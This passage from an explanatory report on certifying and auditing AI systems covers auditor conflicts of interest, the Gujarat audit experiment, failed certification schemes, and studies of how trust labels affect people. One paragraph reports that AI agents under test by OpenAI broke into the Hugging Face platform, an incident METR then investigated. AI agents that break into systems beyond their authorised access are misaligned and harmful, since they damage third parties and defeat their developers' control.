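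| ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems | Auditors who understand quality management but not AI | Faults in the AI system itself |
| Liability | Carelessness that harms someone who can prove it | Harm that the victim never notices, such as an unfair rejection |
| Withdrawal of accreditation or legal status | A certifier whose failures have come to light | Failures that nobody reports |

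Accreditors read a certifier's files and accompany its auditors on some visits. Each EU country has a single, non-profit accreditation body, so a certifier cannot easily choose a lenient one. The impartiality rules for management-system certifiers require someone other than the auditors to decide whether to issue the certificate. Jacobs and colleagues add that the requirements an assessor must meet under the AI Act depend partly on which assessment procedure applies.

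Liability and withdrawal of accreditation deter a certifier only if somebody is likely to discover its failures. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of €60,000 over three years from one client, and would lose €2 million in future profits if it lost its accreditation. Passing that client's doubtful tool then loses money on average only if it adds more than a 3% chance of losing accreditation. The chance may well be lower when the fault is a bias that no single applicant can detect.

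### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from an auditor they hire and pay themselves. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an auditor could not stay with the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

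Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
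- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. Back-checks showed that 41% did. Many reported readings were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

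The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at roughly one factory in ten.

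Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks give an auditor little reason to be strict if factories can still choose a lenient one, and random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Even fairly rare back-checks can be powerful. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

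The method would be harder to apply to AI. Two laboratories sampling the same chimney should get similar results, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether a ranking tool is fair. A back-check would work best for tests with a fixed procedure and pass mark, such as comparing the scores of CVs with and without a career break. The factories cleaned up because a regulator was ready to punish them. Similarly, an accurate report that a ranking tool is biased will help applicants only if customers or authorities act on it.

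### A privacy seal found on worse websites

A voluntary seal can even be a sign that a site is less trustworthy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used automated tests to check about half a million popular websites for problems such as spam and unwanted tracking software. Of the 924 sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when he accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

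A lax test can make a seal meaningless, but it doesn't by itself explain why a seal would be a sign of a bad site. Unless TRUSTe was somehow more willing to pass bad sites than good ones, bad sites must have been more eager to apply, which is an extreme form of the self-selection problem. The share of bad sites among seal holders also grew as the scheme expanded, from none of the first 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This second comparison is rougher because Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour.

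TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves. It charged them up to $7,999 a year and revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since 2003 led it to require any change at a member site. Its terms forbade the public to rely on its certifications.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe's rules did not limit the number of emails, so some sites may have failed his tests while meeting the requirements. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the tests. But his doubts about TRUSTe gained support when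 the FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, settled a complaint alleging that the company had skipped promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among its 287 in the sample, although so small a number could be due to chance. It checked applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. But it had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants. An AI certifier that tests thoroughly could likewise lose the market to one that mostly reads forms, at least while buyers cannot tell their seals apart.

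### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two well-known failures happened under compulsory certification schemes. In one, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body from the late 1990s, reviewed the company's design documents and quality system. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

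TÜV Rheinland was also a victim of the deception, and the rules did not clearly require it to do more. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. German courts rejected one patient's claim for damages, while French appeal courts found the certifier negligent in 2021. The EU has since required surprise audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

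The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's own employees, rather than an outside certifier, do much of the safety approval work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the agency did not fully understand the change when it approved the aircraft.

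Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Some of the employees authorised to act for the agency knew this and did not report it. In response, Congress gave the agency more control over which employees may act for it and banned companies from interfering with their work.

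An assessor who sees only what a company has prepared can miss a fraud, and an AI company could give the assessor a better version of its tool than the one it sells. Boeing erred by treating human oversight as a safety measure without acting on evidence that people were too slow. The AI Act's internal control gives the ranking tool's maker more freedom than Boeing had, because no authority has to approve the tool before sale.

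Surprise checks should be easier for software than for implants, because an assessor could buy access to the ranking tool under another name and submit 200 CVs without visiting anybody. Finding out that something has gone wrong is harder, because a rejected applicant has no evidence comparable to the ruptured implants that surgeons saw or the flight recorders that investigators recovered from the aircraft.

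### Skills and access

Good incentives do not help if a certifier lacks the expertise to examine an AI system or access to it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the country that sell AI assurance, meaning services for measuring and demonstrating whether AI systems are trustworthy. They contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent third-party firms made up only a small part of the market.

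In the roadmap, the government proposed to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. This was a cautious order, since there is little point in licensing assessors before anyone has agreed what they should know. The government also promised work on what information companies should share with assessors, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. But a voluntary code cannot force a company to open its systems to assessors. The plan's future is also less certain now, because the government that published it left office in 2026 and the official website now labels the roadmap as that government's policy.

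An evaluator can depend on the developer it is investigating for expensive access to models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR investigated. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that METR's inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR did some of the analysis with a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased, but a small evaluator would struggle to pay for that much access itself, and one that depends on a developer's goodwill may worry about losing it.

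### Who is in the room when Europe writes its standards?

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

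The European Commission answered that it had no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. But the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. It added that consumer organisations and trade unions take an active part, with EU funding, and that the work needs people who know the industry.

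These figures do not measure influence. A consultant may count as independent while working for a technology company. A company that pays three engineers to draft full time can also achieve more than ten academics who occasionally join a call. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, not just those for AI.

The Commission refused to copy the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict and would therefore exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Avoiding that exclusion is a good reason to reject the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret. An engineer from a company that makes recruitment software could declare that interest and still explain how the software works. But the committee's current code of conduct bars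 participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public has a right to see harmonised standards only once they are cited in the Official Journal. Before that, anyone can comment on a draft during a public consultation. The Commission reviews the drafts, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all of them and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after publication.

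This review can catch a standard that conflicts with the law. It is less suited to catching one that is merely lenient, because the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that satisfies the legal requirements. The Act sets no figures for bias or for the errors overseers must catch, so an easy test may not violate any specific provision.

### Private verifiers with state approval

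California is trying to create a market of approved assessors through its new law, SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill originally gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-designated private organisation had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that legislators considered a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. The final law contains neither protection.

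Dropping the legal protection was probably wise. The developers most likely to be sued would have gained the most from it, so they would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Injured people would then have had to overcome a certificate from an organisation that the developer had chosen and paid.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much more modest. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must by January 2028 draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Nobody has to use one. If a harmed person sues, a court can consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive. The verifiers may take money from the companies they assess if the fee is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result.

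A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the laws, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that only registered auditors may offer AI audits. CalMatters adds that auditors may not accept a job with a company while auditing it or punish employees who report wrongdoing. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as premature because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality. It is fair to say that the standards should come first, but that is also a reason to write them quickly.

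These rules deal with crude conflicts of interest but leave the main one in place. A fixed fee stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer still decides whether to hire the same verifier next year. The two laws require none of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment. But the state agency still has to write the detailed criteria, and it could require verifiers to undergo repeat checks of their work to keep their designation. Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, announced in November that Newsom had released a plan for implementing the state's new AI laws.

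Illinois has gone further for the most powerful AI systems. A law signed there in July requires major developers of advanced models to have an independent audit every year, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The law also covers auditors' access to information and the publication of results, according to the Transparency Coalition. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether a framework for independent verifiers is feasible, PolicyRisk reports.

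Compulsory audits prevent doubtful developers from opting out, and a legal right of access makes an auditor less dependent on their goodwill. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and the regulator usually learned little from them. The risk may be greater with leading AI developers because there are so few of them. An auditor with five possible clients has a strong incentive not to offend any of them, and random assignment does little to help if only two or three auditors are competent. Public experts could do some of the work instead. Stan notes that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

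The Gujarat reforms would be easier to copy for ordinary products such as the ranking tool, which have many makers and whose assessors need less specialised knowledge. The accreditation body could keep a list of approved certifiers and assign one at random to each applicant. Applicants would pay a standard fee into a common fund, and a second laboratory would repeat the main tests on one certified tool in five. If an assessment costs €20,000 and a repeat test €10,000, the repeat tests add €2,000 per applicant, or 10%. Companies would lose the freedom to choose a certifier they know, and some would get one with less experience of recruitment. In a voluntary scheme, they might switch to a rival scheme that lets them choose, so the reform would work best where the law requires a certificate or large customers accept no other certificate.

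## Do certificates make people trust AI, and trust the right systems?

Certification labels usually increase the trust people say they have in an AI system, at least before they use it. It is less clear whether this trust goes to the right systems. Most experiments use labels on imaginary products, so they can't show whether people's trust is justified. The few experiments with working or simulated systems suggest that labels can help people avoid bad systems but can also make people less watchful.

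### Labels and stated trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

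With a certification label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 for low-stakes ones. People still trusted a certified system for hiring, loans or diagnosis less than an uncertified one for music, routes or prices, so the label did not remove their worries about important decisions.

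de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, report three experiments with an invented label. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview, much like the ranking tool. Some of them saw the label and an explanation of it. The third experiment added systems for university admissions, music and television series.

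Participants rated the system's competence, and also its goodwill and integrity, on scales from 1 to 7. In all three experiments, the label raised both kinds of trust and people's intention to use such systems. To make trust in competence comparable with the Swiss ratings, the table gives each rise as a share of the scale. For example, a rise from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale is one sixth of the distance from bottom to top, or 17%.

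| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey, high-stakes uses | 302 | Same people before and after learning about the label | 9% |
| Invented label, first experiment | 128 | Simple label or no label | 16% |
| Invented label, second experiment | 232 | Simple label or no label | 34% |
| Invented label, second experiment | 232 | Detailed label or no label | 44% |
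| Invented label, third experiment | 846 | Detailed label or a statement that the system had none | 13% |

The 13% from the third experiment is probably the best guide to how the general public would react, because that sample was much larger and matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. For the first two experiments, de Almeida and colleagues recruited people through social media and direct messages, and most of them lived in Germany. The same detailed label had less than a third of the effect in the third experiment that it had in the second.

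Unlike the simple label, the detailed one listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The longer text increased trust even though it contained no test results. A certifier could therefore make its label more persuasive by adding words, without testing anything more thoroughly.

### Why the results differ

However, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust increased only if participants trusted the institution that issued the seal.

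This may explain part of the disagreement. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts had checked the system. A supermarket manager who sees an unfamiliar seal on a website gets no such explanation. The experiments with the invented label therefore show how a label can affect people who have just read a reassuring account of it. The researchers didn't check whether participants understood the label, and they acknowledge that its novelty may limit how well the results apply outside the experiment.

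Participants in the Swiss survey rated a system, answered questions about a label and then rated the system again, so many could have guessed that the researchers expected a higher score. The survey had no second group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point rise came from the label. Experiments that show the label to only some participants largely avoid this problem.

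Labels may also work best on systems that people doubt. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trust tipping point", above which a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. The Swiss results fit this, because trust rose more for the high-stakes uses, where it had been lower. But in the third experiment with the invented label, the stakes made no clear difference to the label's effect, even though people were less confident that the high-stakes systems were competent. The tipping point is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

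All these studies asked members of the public, often in the role of an applicant. Applicants have little say in which software an employer uses, whereas the supermarket's managers have a say and can ask for the certificate's scope or a trial period. A label might influence managers less than it does applicants, or it might influence them more if it gives them an excuse to stop looking further.

### What happens when people use a certified system

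In an experiment presented in 2026, Magdalena Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann and colleagues asked 644 participants to judge an AI system before and after using it to identify bacterial infestation. The researchers varied whether the system was certified and how reliable it was.

OwnYourAI, a consulting company, summarises the paper's main results in *Certified But Imperfect*. Before using the system, participants gave the certified version an average trust score of 3.53, compared with 3.19 for the uncertified one. They were also less vigilant towards the certified version, scoring 3.67 compared with 3.87. After they had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected either score. The system's reliability during use mattered most.

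However, an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre involved in the study, says such effects occur because certificates raise expectations beyond what they can guarantee. A certificate could therefore backfire on the maker of a product whose faults are easy to see.

It is encouraging that experience outweighed the certificate, but this may not happen with the ranking tool. Recruiters seldom find out that they turned away a good applicant, so they may have no bad experience to correct their first impression of the tool. A certificate's effect could therefore last longest when people cannot judge the product for themselves, which is also when they most need a certificate.

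The drop in vigilance is a particular problem for certificates that cover human oversight. Suppose an uncertified ranking tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and recruiters catch 70% of them, so 15 get through. If recruiters relax and catch only 60% of a certified tool's errors, that tool has to make a quarter fewer errors, 37 or 38, just to keep the number that get through at about 15. The experiment measured vigilance with a score, not a catch rate, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

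Tausch and colleagues compared a certificate with a mathematical proof. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. One group was told that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser's processes as unbiased. Another was told that the automated adviser's developers had formally verified that it would respect customers' preferences. Formal verification covers every possible input, so it could guarantee, for example, that a cautious customer never receives a high-risk portfolio. A third group was told nothing about quality checks, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

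Neither the certificate nor the proof made much difference to trust. The main outcome that did differ was how well people thought they understood their adviser. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified adviser, compared with €50,000, but Tausch and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. It could be due to chance, and the money was imaginary. The experiment is therefore at most weak evidence that a proof can influence what people do without changing how much trust they report.

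Participants' trust did change considerably when they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. One successful investment is weak evidence of good advice, because it may just be luck. A proof is much stronger evidence about the property it covers, but few people can judge what it means. As a result, people may trust a product that got lucky and remain unconvinced by a certifier's excellent technical work.

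### Do labels help people rely on the right systems?

OwnYourAI also reports that, in the bacteria experiment, participants who used an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This is useful because even an unreliable system is sometimes right.

People who follow all advice more readily will also follow more of the correct advice, so following more correct advice does not by itself show better judgement. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time. A certificate raises the share of its right answers that people follow from 60% to 70%, and the share of its wrong answers from 40% to 50%. In 100 decisions, people will be right 60 times either way, because the five extra right answers they accept cancel out the five extra wrong ones. The certificate improves their decisions only if it raises their acceptance of right answers more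 than their acceptance of wrong ones, or if the system is right more than half the time.

The lemons-market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which people could delegate decisions to simulated AI systems, is a clearer test of whether people choose well. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%, but a third of the bad systems also received the accuracy label. We can use these figures to calculate how much the label could help.

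| Bad systems out of ten | Right answers from a system chosen at random | Right answers from a system with a good label |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% |
| Six | 45% | 65% |
| Nine | 23% | 34% |

The label was imperfect but valuable. When six in ten systems were bad, a labelled system was right about as often as a randomly chosen one when three in ten were bad. Erlei and colleagues found that the label also improved participants' results by about enough to offset that doubling of bad systems.

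The label helped much less when nine in ten systems were bad. A "good" label was then wrong about two times out of three, and participants also interpreted the label less accurately. They had to weigh it against the share of bad systems on the market, which is difficult even with a calculator.

The label helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated, so they missed some of its benefit. When seven in ten systems were good, a labelled system was right 81% of the time, yet participants still made too many decisions themselves.

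More information did not solve this problem. Another group saw both accuracy and data quality, which together showed them exactly which systems were good. The researchers tested this only in the market where nine in ten systems were bad. Participants avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they could have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

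A certificate can therefore steer people away from bad products without persuading them to use good ones. Whether this reluctance is a mistake depends on the case. In the experiment, a system that was right 90% of the time was plainly worth using. But a manager might reasonably hesitate to use a tool for ranking applicants if its errors fall mostly on one group, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

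The labels in this experiment were also unusually convenient because they were free, covered all ten systems and appeared side by side on the same screen. In a real market, many products have no certificate, and customers have to decide what its absence means.

### Systems without a label

Seeing one certified system can reduce people's trust in the next, uncertified one. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked participants to rate two systems in turn. Half of the participants saw a label on the first system, and none saw a label on the second.

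Participants who had just seen a certified system rated the second system's competence at an average of 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who had not. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Their trust in its goodwill and integrity was not significantly lower. The researchers had told everybody that the second system had no certification label, so the difference came from the contrast with the certified one. Customers on an ordinary website may not make this comparison, because nobody tells them that a certificate is missing.

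It is sometimes right to trust an uncertified product less. In the earlier hypothetical market of ranking tools, a missing certificate was evidence that a tool was unreliable when every tool had applied to a strict certifier, but it was not evidence either way when unreliable tools were much more likely to apply. People who don't know which tools applied can't tell whether a missing certificate is a reason for distrust.

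If certification is slow or expensive, a small company with a good ranking tool could lose customers to a larger rival that gets its certificate first. De Almeida and colleagues see the label as a possible competitive advantage for its holders, but the applicants being ranked benefit only if the certified tools are better.

#### Graded labels

Unlike a simple seal, which is either present or absent, a graded label can also warn people about a poor product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, with red, yellow or green for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and the rest had no label.

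Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with each grade, and participants would pay more for a better grade. An advertising slogan had no effect on trust, with or without a label. The label did not affect how participants later rated the brand, although the brands were invented and had no existing reputation.

Participants treated products without a label much like products with a yellow one. In an earlier study of 102 people, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), Pfeuffer had found the same pattern with labels for data security and privacy. This gives a company with a poor product a good reason to avoid a voluntary scheme. If the ranking tool would get a red label, its maker can keep an average reputation by not applying. A company that expects yellow gains little from paying for an assessment, so perhaps only those expecting green will apply.

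Pfeuffer's participants did not treat a missing label as a bad sign, and nothing about the imaginary products suggested that their makers were hiding a bad grade. Erlei and colleagues describe the economists' theory that when sellers can prove their quality for free, all but the worst will do so, and customers can then take a lack of proof as a bad sign. Making the label compulsory would remove the problem, because a product could no longer pass as average by having no label.

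People who know less about AI may benefit least from a label, even though they need it most. In further analyses, Pfeuffer found that among people who knew more about AI, green labels tended to raise trust more and red labels tended to lower it more. This may be because they better understood what the seven underlying criteria meant.

Pfeuffer set no thresholds for the three colours, since the aim was to learn how people react to them. The designers of a real scheme would have to decide, for example, whether excellent security can make up for mediocre fairness. If it can, a ranking tool that treats people with career breaks badly might still get a green label. Separate grades for security, accuracy and fairness would prevent this but would be harder to take in at a glance.

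### What people want from a certificate

Sarah Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay people about AI certification for a paper they presented in 2026. OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, reports that lay people were more positive and saw a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while experts wanted to know how thorough the certification process was before they trusted the result.

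Both groups preferred certificates from independent organisations or government agencies. Private companies had little support, with only one lay participant favouring them. In 12 interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, people similarly wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they assess. Most participants would presumably be uneasy to learn that the ranking tool's maker can choose and pay its own certifier. Since trust in the issuer seems to matter so much, a label might increase trust less if it stated who had paid for the assessment. Such caution would be sensible, given how auditors in Gujarat behaved when the factories paid them.

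The groups also disagreed about when to repeat the checks. Experts wanted a new check whenever the system changed, while lay people preferred an annual review. Lay people may find a yearly date easier to understand than a rule about which software changes count.

For high-risk systems, both groups supported compulsory certification, tests in realistic conditions and stronger government oversight. Experts added that when AI supports doctors, an assessor should evaluate the doctor and the system together. This is the same principle as testing recruiters with the ranking tool, and the certificate would then describe more than the software.

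#### Labels that people misunderstand

People may trust a label without understanding what it covers. Scharowski and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees whether the Swiss label's four criteria meant what they had expected. Eleven said yes for security, nine for data protection and eight for reliability. Only two said yes for "fair user interaction", which requires, among other things, that the provider treat all users equally and not set different prices based on their data.

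Even a familiar word like "reliability" can mislead people. Under the Swiss label, it includes keeping the service running without interruption, which a ranking tool could do while producing bad rankings. Some interviewees noted the lack of information about how often a system was right, and a few feared that the label could lead to "blind trust" without it. In the survey, only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet average trust still rose.

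Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues understood seals for formal verification least but wanted verification most. They may have liked the idea of a guarantee without knowing which property it covered. A robo-adviser that provably gives cautious customers low-risk portfolios could still charge them too much, so an explanation of the seal would need to make clear that the guarantee doesn't cover fees.

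Fake labels are another concern. In the 2026 interviews, experts suggested digital labels and cryptographic checks, while lay people wanted strict laws and penalties. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem*, a company survey of 1,560 UK adults, suggests that most people would not check a label themselves. About 72% had never checked whether a trust mark was genuine or would not know how, and 32% thought they recognised at least one of three marks the company had made up. The survey was not about AI, and some people may have ticked a box by mistake, but it shows that recognising a mark is a weak way to tell whether it is genuine.

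A cryptographic label would help these people only if their browser or app checked it automatically. Even then, the check would prove only that the certifier had issued the label. It would not show whether the certificate covered an older version of the tool unless it also compared version numbers.

### Does promised oversight create unwarranted trust?

People can also gain confidence from hearing that a person oversees an AI system, whether or not that person improves its decisions. The In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI* reports that a growing number of studies have found people are more comfortable with high-risk uses of AI when a human is involved. The evidence that overseers reduce the risks is weaker. The article does not say how large the effect on trust is, so it cannot show whether a promise of oversight reassures people more than a certificate does.

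According to In-Mind, people may react this way because they expect a human to notice mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision, listen to objections or take the blame if something goes wrong. Each expectation is reasonable only in some workplaces, so an assessor could check each one separately for the ranking tool.

| What an applicant might expect | What would have to be true |
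|---|---|
| A recruiter will notice mistakes | Recruiters catch planted errors under their normal workload |
| Somebody will consider my circumstances | Recruiters read the application as well as the score |
| I can get an explanation | Recruiters can find out what lowered the score |
| I can ask for a different decision | Recruiters have the authority and time to change it |
| Somebody will take responsibility | The supermarket names a person who must answer complaints |

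A recruiter with 24 seconds for each application would meet few of these conditions. The supermarket could still truthfully write on its website that "a member of our team reviews every application". An applicant might trust the process more as a result, without learning anything about how well the review works.

Such trust can grow while decisions get worse. The recruiters in the earlier example caught most of the tool's errors but could introduce more new ones than they removed. Hearing that people check the tool would be more reassuring than hearing that it works alone, even though the tool made fewer mistakes alone.

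But human involvement can have value without improving accuracy. A rejected applicant may care a great deal about explaining a two-year career break to somebody who can change the decision. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for focusing on reducing risk and neglecting such other purposes of human involvement. If the supermarket offers a real chance to object, applicants have good reason to trust it more on that point, but not to assume that its first decisions are more accurate.

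A certificate can also promise human oversight. The detailed label that de Almeida and colleagues used lists seven principles, including human agency and oversight. Because participants saw all seven together, the experiment cannot show how much that principle contributed to the rise in trust. The experiment also gave participants no information about whether anyone could oversee the system well.

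Researchers could test whether promising human oversight creates unwarranted trust. They could tell all applicants that recruiters review the tool's decisions, and how often those recruiters wrongly overrule it. One group would be told nothing more, a second that the recruiters catch 70% of the tool's errors, and a third that they catch 20%. If the first group trusted the process as much as the second, even when the true figure was 20%, the promise alone would be misleading. A certifier that had already tested the recruiters could avoid this problem by printing the measured figures next to the claim of human oversight.

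## Does certification reduce harm?

No study appears to have measured whether AI systems cause less harm once they are certified. The best evidence for certificates comes from workplace safety, where researchers can count injuries. In three North American studies, firms that obtained a safety certificate reduced injuries by 14% to 28% more than similar firms without one. Certifying AI may not work as well, because the harm from AI is often harder to see and the company responsible seldom pays for it.

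### Better firms or improved firms?

To show that certifying the ranking tool reduces harm, a researcher would have to count harms, such as suitable applicants wrongly rejected by the tool, and find fewer of them with the certificate than without it. The number of audits completed or certificates issued doesn't measure harm.

Simply comparing organisations with and without a certificate can mislead. The UK government promotes Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security, by saying that organisations with its controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme may have caused some of that gap, if organisations became more secure in order to pass, but careful organisations may also have been more likely to apply. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

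Records from before certification help. Suppose that certified ranking tools wrongly reject 20 in every 1,000 suitable applicants and uncertified tools reject 40, so the certificate seems to halve the harm. Two years earlier, before anyone had a certificate, the same two groups of tools rejected 25 and 42. The certified group improved by 5 and the other by 2, which leaves an effect of 3. The other 17 points of the gap were there from the start. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Many studies express the result as a ratio:

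(20 ÷ 25) ÷ (40 ÷ 42) = 0.84, or a 16% reduction relative to uncertified tools

The method assumes that certified and uncertified firms would have changed at the same pace without certification. If a company hires a head of testing who improves the tool and also applies for a certificate, researchers using this method would mistake her improvements for an effect of the certificate. They try to limit this problem by matching each certified firm with a similar uncertified one, but they can match firms only on characteristics they can observe.

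Certification can still be useful if only good makers seek a certificate, because it helps a supermarket find them. Fewer job applicants are then harmed if enough customers switch to those makers. But a law that requires every maker to have a certificate removes this benefit. Such a law can reduce harm only if it makes companies improve or keeps bad products off the market.

### New York's bias audits

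The closest thing to a trial of outside checks on AI is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare the tools' results by sex and race every year, and must publish a summary. The audit falls short of certification because the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

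For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

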